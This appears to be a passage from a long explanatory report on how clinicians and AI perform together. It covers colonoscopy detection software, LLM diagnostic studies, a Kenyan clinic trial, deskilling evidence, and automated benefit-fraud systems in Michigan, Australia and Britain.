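During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and removes growths called adenomas, some of which would otherwise become cancer. CADe software marks suspicious places on the live video. Researchers usually judge it by the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Sánchez describes two randomised trials in which computer-aided detection (CADe) raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% among 685 patients and from 20.3% to 29.1% among 1,058. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* summarises a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which the rate rose from 36.7% to 44.7%. Some of those trials examined each patient twice in a row to see what the first examination had missed. In these, doctors missed 16.1% of adenomas with CADe and 35.3% without it. The gain depends partly on the product. *Comparative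 Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* compared systems across 48 trials and found relative increases of 15% to 26% for the three with the best evidence.

With CADe, doctors find more growths, especially small ones. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer Through AI-Enhanced Liquid Biopsy, Endoscopy* reports that CADe increased the detection of advanced growths, which are more dangerous, only from 11.5% to 12.7%. That is 12 more patients per 1,000 found to have an advanced growth, compared with 80 more found to have an adenoma of any kind.

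*Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 1,356 participants in hospitals that already had high detection rates. CADe was no worse overall, but it increased detection significantly only among people whose earlier stool test had been positive. The extra findings were mainly tiny adenomas, which meant that patients had to return more often for follow-up.

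Neither of the two trials that Sánchez describes measured cases of bowel cancer or deaths from it. Removing adenomas is a sensible way to prevent cancer, so some benefit is likely, but its size is unknown and patients have to undergo extra procedures. For this reason, current clinical guidance neither recommends CADe for routine use nor advises against it. The trials compare doctors with and without the software but cannot test it alone, because it cannot perform a colonoscopy.

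### Open-ended diagnosis

Diagnosing a patient from a history and test results is a different task, because the doctor has no marked spot to inspect. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from late 2023 in which 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which physicians had GPT-4 scored the proposed diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

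People had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference of 2 points had a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

The physicians may have seen good answers and rejected them (underreliance), which would lower r1 in the formula. Or their questions may have drawn worse answers than the researchers' carefully developed prompt did, which would lower a. Goh and colleagues emphasise the wording of prompts, but they did not test which explanation was correct. The model's score is also based on only three attempts at the six cases.

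The result did not hold for every task, even with GPT-4, which is now an old model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients' care, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students who used an LLM put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. These students had more to gain than experienced physicians because their own judgement was so often wrong. The design of the tool may matter too, and *From Tool to Teammate* tested a version of GPT-4 built for collaboration with physicians.

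Liu and colleagues combined 52 studies of clinicians working with AI, an analysis summarised in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*. Clinicians did about seven percentage points better with AI than without it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, but fewer than half of the teams outperformed both the clinicians and the AI working separately, and some did worse. AI therefore usually helps clinicians, but the team often does no better than the AI alone.

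HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* also reports that, in the analysis, junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones, and clinicians benefited more when they saw the AI's output together with the case than when they had to make a judgement first. The second finding complicates the common advice to form one's own view before looking at the AI's answer. A clinician who has already committed to a diagnosis may find it easier to resist a wrong answer, but she may also resist right ones, which are much more common if the software is accurate.

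Newer AI systems can outperform physicians by a large margin. Hindustan Times reports that in a 2026 study in *Nature*, an autonomous system called MIRA correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases in simulated health records, compared with 78.1% for physicians. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a comparison in which OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302.

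Some comparisons are less fair to physicians than others. A Microsoft system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, but the physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Such comparisons also don't show how well physicians would do with the same system. In the simulated Spanish consultations, Cusacovich and colleagues found no significant difference between AI-assisted doctors and the AI alone, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large advantage for either.

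### A trial with real patients in Kenya

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested an LLM, GPT-4o, in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, provide much of the care there. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of them to use the model and 51 to work without it. The model checked each record as the officer filled it in and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with advice.

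The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care elsewhere, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. It happened to 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher.

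The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the other group. The trial could reliably detect a benefit only if the AI at least halved treatment failure, so its results make a large benefit unlikely but don't rule out a small one. A small benefit could be worthwhile because the model cost about four cents per patient.

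Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits rated the AI group's diagnoses, notes and treatment plans more highly. The higher ratings may partly reflect the model's own writing, because officers could copy its suggestions into their notes.

The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They considered the model's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Yet the officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts judged the officer's choice unjustified in 716 cases, and in at least 521 of those the officer had followed the advice only partly or not at all.

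This looks like underreliance in ordinary practice, and it may help explain why better advice did not clearly produce better outcomes. But most patients in primary care recover whatever the officer does, and some officers may have had good, unrecorded reasons for not following the advice. The trial had no group in which the model made the decisions, so it can't show whether following more of the advice would have prevented treatment failures.

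### Patients who ask a chatbot

Members of the public know less about medicine than clinicians, so they might gain the most from an LLM. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 adults in Britain in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant read descriptions of everyday medical problems, written as if the participant were the patient. They named the conditions that might be responsible and chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

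Some participants consulted an LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the LLM users. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action.

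The models themselves had the necessary knowledge. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| Stage | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| **Model alone, given the full description** | 94.9% |
| **Model's replies to a participant** | About 69% |
| **Participant's final answer** | Less than 34.5% |

Some of the information never reached the models. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with only part of the relevant information, though in seven of those the participant supplied more later. A doctor would have asked about the missing symptoms, but someone without medical training may not know that a stiff neck matters when they have a headache.

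Participants were also hardly better than chance at picking the correct conditions from the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two participants described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but a model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

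The comparison may somewhat exaggerate the loss. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, so a model that listed several conditions had more chances than a participant who listed one. Participants were also responding to an imaginary illness, whereas people with real symptoms might describe them more fully, or panic and leave more out.

All three models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But the old ones already named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full description, so more medical knowledge could improve that figure only slightly. To help the user, a newer model would have to ask for missing symptoms and make clear which possibility matters most. Developers need to test this with real people. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with an LLM playing the patient, the simulated patient named a relevant condition in 60.7%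 of cases, and its results did not predict which problems real people would find difficult.

### Should people defer to a more accurate system?

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that doctors who supervise AI may soon make care worse. According to Medical Economics' summary of the essay, they say LLMs already outperform physicians at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing some chronic diseases. When an AI is consistently better than a person at a task, the person will often change right answers to wrong ones. They predict that autonomous AI could be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

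*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. Combining people with AI produced better results than people alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. The essay attributes the worse results partly to distrust of algorithms, which is strongest among highly trained experts, and partly to a possible loss of unaided skill.

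This argument grows stronger as software improves. Suppose the hospital's software becomes right in 98% of cases and the doctor's habits stay the same. By the formula, joint accuracy is then 92.7%, more than five points below the software's. In every 1,000 cases, the doctor corrects only 6 of the software's errors and rejects about 59 of its right answers. To avoid making the results worse, she would have to accept about 98% of its right answers while rejecting half of the wrong ones.

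Trials have tested some autonomous systems with real patients. Sánchez describes a trial of software that screens for diabetic eye disease without a specialist checking the images. Among 900 people with diabetes, the software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. In another trial, cited in the *JAMA* essay, patients who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

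The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations. Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, who co-wrote it, also have a financial interest in its conclusion, since Neal runs the AI health company Curai Health and Vinod has invested in Curai and OpenAI. That is a reason to examine the evidence closely, but it doesn't make the reasoning wrong.

A more serious objection is that the "AI alone" in many experiments had human help. In the study by Goh and colleagues, clinicians had already examined the patients, decided which findings mattered and written the summaries that GPT-4 received. Bean and colleagues showed that a model can become much less useful when someone without medical training supplies the information. The objection is weaker for systems that take the patient's history themselves. Google's AMIE outperformed physicians in 159 simulated consultations, and physicians judged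 that it drew out patients' complaints better. But physicians cannot discover anything by touch in a simulated patient, so the objection remains strong wherever the diagnosis depends on a physical examination.

People can also catch errors that software cannot detect from its data. In the AI group of the MASAI trial, radiologists recalled 169 women because of symptoms the women had reported. Software that scores only the image would miss a lump that doesn't show on it. In Kenya, 42 of the 1,000 red alerts came with advice that experts considered at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and an officer who followed every alert would have acted on that advice each time.

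These examples show that supervision can prevent harm, but not that it prevents more than it causes. That depends on how serious the errors are, which the accuracy formula doesn't include. In the original example, the doctor prevented 30 errors and introduced 54. Her supervision would still reduce total harm if the errors she prevented were, on average, more than 1.8 times as harmful as those she introduced. For example, a doctor who stops a fatal drug dose but orders a few unnecessary blood tests may reduce total harm, even if she and the AI together are less accurate than the AI alone.

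Replacing the doctor with more software may not catch the remaining errors either. *Beyond autonomy*, which argues for AI as a teammate rather than an autonomous doctor, cites a Stanford study in which researchers combined the best individual AI agents into one system. Diagnostic accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.7%. This suggests that good components don't necessarily make a good system, though the result concerns one design and other combinations may work better.

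Current evidence best supports deferring to AI on narrow tasks such as eye screening, where the software receives all the information it needs and researchers have measured its errors in patients like those it will be used on. The case is weaker for a first consultation, where someone still has to find out what is wrong and what the patient wants.

Hospitals can also divide the work between doctors and software. Rajpurkar proposes letting AI read the X-rays on which it is confident and leaving the rest to clinicians, who would see the AI's output only when they were unsure. UpDoc, a system the FDA cleared in 2025, gives people with type 2 diabetes insulin dosing instructions. Clinicians set the targets and limits in advance, and the software can withhold its advice or tell the patient to seek help.

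## Do clinicians lose skills when software does part of the work?

The formula for joint accuracy treats the doctor's own accuracy as fixed, but months of working with software could change it. If her unaided judgement gets worse, which researchers call deskilling, she will catch fewer of the software's errors and do worse whenever it is off. *Is AI ruining our skills* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

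There is little direct evidence of skill loss from medical AI, and most of it comes from colonoscopy, where many hospitals already record how often doctors find adenomas. Sánchez searched for such evidence and found only one study.

### Forgetting, inattention and never learning

Lack of practice is the simplest explanation for deskilling. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system that did not involve AI for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they could no longer remember how to do several routine tasks.

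Software may also change how doctors scan the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes an eye-tracking experiment in which viewers' eyes travelled less across colonoscopy videos when computer-aided detection (CADe) was on. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) suggests that doctors who are used to supervising software may become less motivated and focused, and feel less responsible for their decisions, when they work without it.

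Clinicians would probably forget a skill slowly and need practice to regain it. A habit of waiting for the software's marks, however, could form within weeks and might fade soon after the software is gone.

A trainee who has always worked with the marks has no skill to lose, but may never learn to find growths without them. To study that, researchers can compare trainees who learned with and without software. To study loss, they need doctors who already had the skill. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define what they should measure:

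skilling effect = average result of people who have just lost the software − average result, at the same time, of people who never had it

A negative number indicates deskilling. Researchers have to measure both groups at the same time because patients, workloads and experience change over the months, with or without software. The two main studies compared doctors with their own earlier results and had no group of doctors who never used CADe.

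### The Polish study

Four Polish endoscopy centres introduced computer-aided detection (CADe) in late 2021. After that, the software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before CADe was introduced with those from the software-free days in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

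These doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before CADe was introduced and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. The confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

A change in the patients is harder to rule out. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with CADe. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But they did not know why 37% of the patients had come, and people from a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas to find. They also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which Zhou considers an important gap.

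Detection on days with CADe was 25.3%, which was also lower than before the software arrived. If the doctors had become worse at finding adenomas, the software made up for only about half of the loss. But if the new patients had fewer adenomas, that would explain the lower detection both with and without CADe. The study doesn't show which explanation is correct.

The fall also varied widely between centres. Detection dropped from 39.7% to 27.6% at the centre with the highest initial rate, and from 21.7% to 20.9% at the centre with the lowest. Unusually good three-month periods tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, and the researchers accept that this could explain part of the decline.

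Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. But doctors with almost 28 years of experience on average were also unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. If CADe did cause the fall, a change in attention is a more likely explanation than forgetting.

If doctors' unaided detection really fell, the trials in which CADe raised detection would be harder to interpret. When the same doctors work both with and without the software, weaker unaided performance makes the software look better. In Poland, detection with CADe was 2.9 percentage points higher than without it in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than before it was introduced. Zhou cautions that applying this argument to earlier trials would require checking whether the doctors in their control groups had also been using CADe.

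### The Norwegian study

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without CADe, then with it, then without it again. Six had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and seven between 100 and 1,000. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

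| | Before CADe | With CADe | After CADe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Inexperienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only statistically significant change was the inexperienced doctors' gain while CADe was on. They seem to have kept part of that gain, but the doctors with higher detection rates did more of the colonoscopies in the last phase, while three of the others did only 14, 17 and 25. That shift would have raised the group's detection rate to 35.8% even if all seven doctors had kept their original rates.

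These figures could also hide a modest loss of skill. In the last phase, the inexperienced doctors' patients were older, and fewer of them had inflammatory bowel disease. Both changes make polyps of this size more common. These doctors also had, on average, 17 more months of practice, which should have improved their detection. The experienced doctors' results are easier to interpret because they performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies in each phase and their patients changed less.

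### Why the results differ

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Length of study** | 6 months | About 3½ years |
| **Unaided colonoscopies, before and after** | 795 and 648 | Experienced: 1,075 and 1,045; inexperienced: 678 and 476 |
| **When the later unaided work took place** | On days without CADe, while doctors still used it on other days | After CADe had gone |
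| **What counted as a detection** | An adenoma or cancer | A polyp of at least 5 mm, with size judged by eye |
| **Sample size** | No advance calculation | Planned to detect a 5-point rise while CADe was on |
| **Odds of detection afterwards, relative to before** | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | Experienced: 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12); inexperienced: 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The studies contradict each other less than their headlines suggest. For experienced doctors, the two confidence intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, so a fall of roughly two to five percentage points from a detection rate of about 28% would be compatible with both studies.

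Their measures also differ. In Poland, the average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the growths that doctors were no longer finding were probably the less dangerous kind. Many of those may have been smaller than 5 mm, in which case the Norwegian measure would not have shown a similar decline.

Timing may matter even more. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using CADe on other days, and suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using it. That would be consistent with doctors having a habit of waiting for the software's marks. But a hospital that has bought the software will normally keep using it, so the Polish conditions are closer to those in a clinic where the system is occasionally unavailable.

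The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have paid little attention to CADe, since their detection didn't improve when it was on. Doctors who ignore the software are unlikely to lose skills because of it.

### Three years in Japan

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a Japanese centre that had computer-aided detection (CADe) in half of its endoscopy rooms from 2021 to 2023. They compared 2,356 patients examined with CADe to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Fifty-three endoscopists performed the examinations, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the centre introduced CADe kept improving in their unaided work, while those with lower rates showed no significant change.

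Like the Polish doctors, these endoscopists worked both with and without CADe during the same period, so the result is evidence against a lasting decline under those conditions. But Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. The study also excluded examinations by novices. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the findings reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of CADe systems.

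Henry and East (2026) interpret the same data less favorably in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*. They argue that a high adenoma detection rate predicts fewer later cancers because it reflects a careful search. Software that helps doctors find more tiny adenomas could raise the rate without making the search more careful, and might distract them from serious growths. In the Japanese study, invasive cancers made up 1.8% of findings without CADe and 0.7% with it, while adenomas with high-grade abnormalities made up 4.6% and 3.0%.

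These percentages appear to be shares of all the growths found, because they don't fit the number of patients. If so, every tiny extra growth that CADe finds lowers the share of serious ones, even if doctors miss none of the serious ones. The counts are more informative. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers report 79 high-grade adenomas without CADe and 72 with it, almost no difference between groups of equal size. The gap in cancers, 31 without CADe and 16 with it, is harder to dismiss, since chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. But these cancers averaged 2 cm across, and the researchers argue that finding growths of that size is unlikely to depend on CADe. They think the two groups of patients more likely differed in some unrecorded way.

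Other studies give the worry limited support. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* analysed 17,604 colonoscopies and found advanced adenomas in 5.6% of patients when doctors used AI and 5.7% when they didn't. In a randomised trial of 1,373 people reported in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, the rates were 5.5% with computer-aided detection (CADe) and 7.6% without, a difference that chance could explain. The pooled analysis of earlier trials found a slightly higher number of advanced growths with CADe.

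### Learning with AI

*Tool and Tutor* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on how AI affects beginners, involving 336 second-year medical students at a Chinese hospital. After a one-hour lecture, the students watched a 25-minute recorded lesson on diagnosing lung cancer. In half of the groups, the lecturer worked through AI annotations on the example scans. The students then judged 30 new scans, half of which showed cancer, with or without AI. The figures below follow from the paper's regression results.

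| | Correct out of 30 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 20.3 | 79% | 57% |
| **AI in the lesson only** | 21.3 | 75% | 67% |
| **AI in the test only** | 22.6 | 71% | 80% |
| **AI in both** | 24.4 | 83% | 79% |

Training with AI improved students' accuracy when they worked without it, so it did not stop them from learning. But having AI in only the lesson or only the test made students miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. Students who had it in both caught the most cancers. They also followed the AI's correct advice more often than students who first used it in the test, and were no more likely to follow its wrong advice.

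The students took the test soon after a short lesson, so the experiment provides little evidence about skills that develop over years. No one who used AI in the test was retested without it, so the experiment also couldn't show whether relying on the tool had slowed their learning. Lenharo describes a trial by the AI company Anthropic that comes closer to testing this, though in software engineers. The trial gave 52 engineers a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then a quiz on what they had learned. Those with the assistant averaged 50%, against 67% for the others, and did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code. The engineers could let the assistant do the work, whereas in the Chinese experiment a lecturer used the AI's output to teach.

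In another Polish study, long-term training with CADe seemed to help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) examined the first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies of six newly trained endoscopists. The three who had trained with CADe found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the three who had trained without it. The CADe-trained doctors may have learned to inspect the bowel more thoroughly. But with only three doctors in each group, and no random assignment, the gap could reflect differences between the doctors rather than their training.

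### Which lost skills matter?

Some skills may not be worth preserving. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue in a letter that the Polish study shows "skill reallocation", in which clinicians practise part of a task less once a tool reliably does it, and turn their attention to something else. An endoscopist who lets software look for polyps could concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths need treatment. The letter compares this shift with the use of calculators and autopilots.

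If doctors were using their freed attention to find more growths, detection with the software on should have been higher than before it arrived. That happened among the inexperienced Norwegian doctors, but not among their experienced colleagues or the doctors in Poland. Neither study measured whether doctors made better treatment decisions, so the freed attention could have helped there.

Van de Sande and colleagues also say that reallocation becomes unsafe if hospitals don't preserve the skills people need when the software is missing, faulty or misleading. How much skill that takes depends on the task. Someone who has forgotten long division can still notice that a calculator's answer is ten times too large. But to notice that the software missed a polyp, an endoscopist needs the same skill the software was supposed to replace.

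The comparison with autopilots also gives reason for concern. In their reply to the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite research in which heavy automation weakened pilots' manual flying skills.

Not every doctor needs to keep every skill. A hospital could rely on a few experts to check a sample of scans, and developers need such experts to label the cases they use to train and test new software. Relying on a few experts is harder in colonoscopy, because the doctor holding the camera is often the only person searching and the video may go unreviewed.

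Van de Sande and colleagues recommend practicing regularly with the software off and keeping separate records of performance with and without it. A hospital that recorded only the results with CADe on could miss a decline in its doctors' unaided work. It is still unknown whether practicing without the software prevents deskilling. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is no established solution yet.

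## What happened when fraud findings were issued without human review?

In the studies discussed so far, clinicians could reject the software's answer before it affected a patient. But at benefit agencies in Michigan, Australia and Britain, data matches led almost directly to accusations or stopped payments. In Michigan, software issued many of the fraud findings by itself. In Britain, staff made each decision, but they had stopped doing the check most likely to reveal a false match.

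### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced its 30-year-old computer system with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost $47 million. The state wanted to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to a University of Michigan (2024) briefing. Gilman reports that the state also laid off a third of the agency's staff, including almost all its fraud investigators.

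MiDAS compared what claimants reported for each week with the wages their employers reported for each quarter. To estimate weekly earnings, it spread a quarter's wages evenly over the weeks. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight. MiDAS would average her wages to $500 a week and find $500 of undeclared income in each of those eight weeks, even though she truthfully reported earning nothing. Some of the data were also incomplete, partly because the agency had not transferred its old records accurately.

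MiDAS did not distinguish fraud from honest errors. Even a real discrepancy doesn't show that someone lied, because people misread forms and employers make mistakes.

When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. Gilman's account of what followed relies largely on a federal court's summary of claimants' allegations. The agency didn't email, write or call to tell people that the questionnaire was there. MiDAS was searching several years of old claims, so many of them no longer received benefits and had no reason to log in. If they didn't reply, or answered yes to one of the questions, MiDAS automatically found them guilty of fraud.

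The agency then demanded up to four times the original benefits, plus interest, without explaining the facts behind the finding. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but the agency often sent its letters to the wrong address and left more than 90% of calls to its help line unanswered.

The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes two of these claimants, both of whom got their money back. Grant Bauserman received a bill for $19,910 in December 2014. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. It declared its findings void in September 2015, three weeks after he sued. Teddy Broe missed his notices because they went to an online account he had stopped using. The agency first rejected his appeal as late, then cleared him.

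Legal aid offices began receiving large numbers of calls soon after the launch, and by 2014 judges hearing appeals were criticising the agency's evidence. The agency did not stop issuing computer-only findings until August 2015, under pressure from the federal government, a lawsuit and the press.

By then the penalties the state collected had risen from $3 million a year to $69 million. Gilman describes lost homes, suicide attempts and bankruptcies. She gives the number of bankruptcies as more than 1,000 in one passage and more than 11,000 in another, citing different news reports, so the true number is unclear. The state later dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

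### How many of Michigan's findings were wrong?

The two figures that many accounts give for MiDAS, about 40,000 people accused and 93% of accusations wrong, describe different groups of cases. The 93% comes from a first review, reported in Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) describes a much larger review, which the agency finished that August.

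| | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| **First review** | 22,427 | 20,965 (93%) |
| **Full review: decided by computer alone** | 40,195 | About 34,200 (85%) |
| **Full review: also referred to an investigator** | 22,589 | About 9,900 (44%) |
| **Full review: total** | 62,784 | About 44,100 (70%) |

The figure of 40,000 has also been used for different counts. In May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave it as the number of people in roughly 50,000 cases, including cases that staff had handled. By August, the agency counted 49,910 people, and 40,195 was the number of cases that the computer had decided alone and nobody had appealed. Government Technology puts the number of people falsely accused lower, at about 20,000, which matches the reversals in the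 first review.

The best estimate is that 85% of computer-only fraud findings were wrong. When the agency reversed a finding, it withdrew the finding of fraud, but the claimant might still have been overpaid. The agency said that most of the people it cleared had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. It had an interest in saying so, but the explanation is plausible, because comparing two income figures can reveal an overpayment, while proving intent requires other evidence.

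### Australia's Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, ran a scheme popularly known as Robodebt. It compared the annual income employers reported to the tax office with the earnings people declared each fortnight while on benefits. Centrelink had matched these records before, but staff had investigated mismatches and could ask employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, software spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights of the year, or over the period of employment the employer had reported, and recalculated the benefit.

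Suppose, to simplify the rules, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and Centrelink deducts 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 in that fortnight. A woman picks fruit for ten fortnights, earning A$2,600 in each, and claims no benefit. She then has no work for 16 fortnights and receives the full benefit. Her employer reports an annual income of A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight.

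| | Her actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| **Earnings in each fortnight on benefits** | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| **Benefit due each fortnight** | A$500 | A$50 |
| **Benefit due over 16 fortnights** | A$8,000 | A$800 |
| **Benefit paid** | A$8,000 | A$8,000 |
| **Debt** | A$0 | A$7,200 |

The annual income and everything the woman declared are correct. The whole debt comes from counting some of her wages in fortnights when she wasn't working. An average is accurate only for someone who earned about the same amount throughout the year, and people who need benefits for part of a year usually have uneven earnings.

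Centrelink wrote to people asking them to check the annual figure online. The fruit picker might well confirm it, since it was right. The software would average the figure whether she confirmed it or didn't reply. To avoid the debt, she had to find payslips or bank records, sometimes years old, showing when she had earned the money.

Benefit recipients, welfare lawyers and journalists were publicising false debts by early 2017, and tribunal members ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The government kept the scheme going until November 2019, when it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was invalid. In 2021 the court found that the government had unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, who had repaid about A$751 million. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, found in 2023 that the scheme was unfair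 and illegal. It also heard from families who linked relatives' suicides to the debts.

### Britain's child benefit suspensions

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally have to live in the United Kingdom to qualify. In 2025 HMRC began a large-scale search for parents who had moved abroad without telling it. The fullest account is *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog.

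The Home Office, which runs border control, matched claimants' details with passenger information from airlines and gave HMRC a list of people who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Airlines collect this information before departure, so it includes people who never boarded. Because the match used only flights, someone who flew out of Belfast but came home through Dublin and across the land border seemed never to have returned.

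HMRC treated a missing return journey as a sign that the parent might have emigrated. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* reports that another family lost their payments after a five-day holiday in Vienna, although they had flown both ways through Heathrow. The match also covered five years of travel instead of the 12 months used in a 2024 pilot, and HMRC noticed the change only after the rollout had begun. The longer period made HMRC more likely to question parents about absences from before their child was born.

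### What staff checked before payments stopped

HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff decided whether to suspend each payment. During the pilot, experienced staff first searched payroll records for signs that the parent was still working in Britain, which removed 12% of the matches. For the larger rollout, HMRC had to use temporary staff, judged the payroll check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. In the Treasury Committee's *Work of HM Revenue and Customs* (2026), however, HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, told MPs that the aim had been to streamline the operation.

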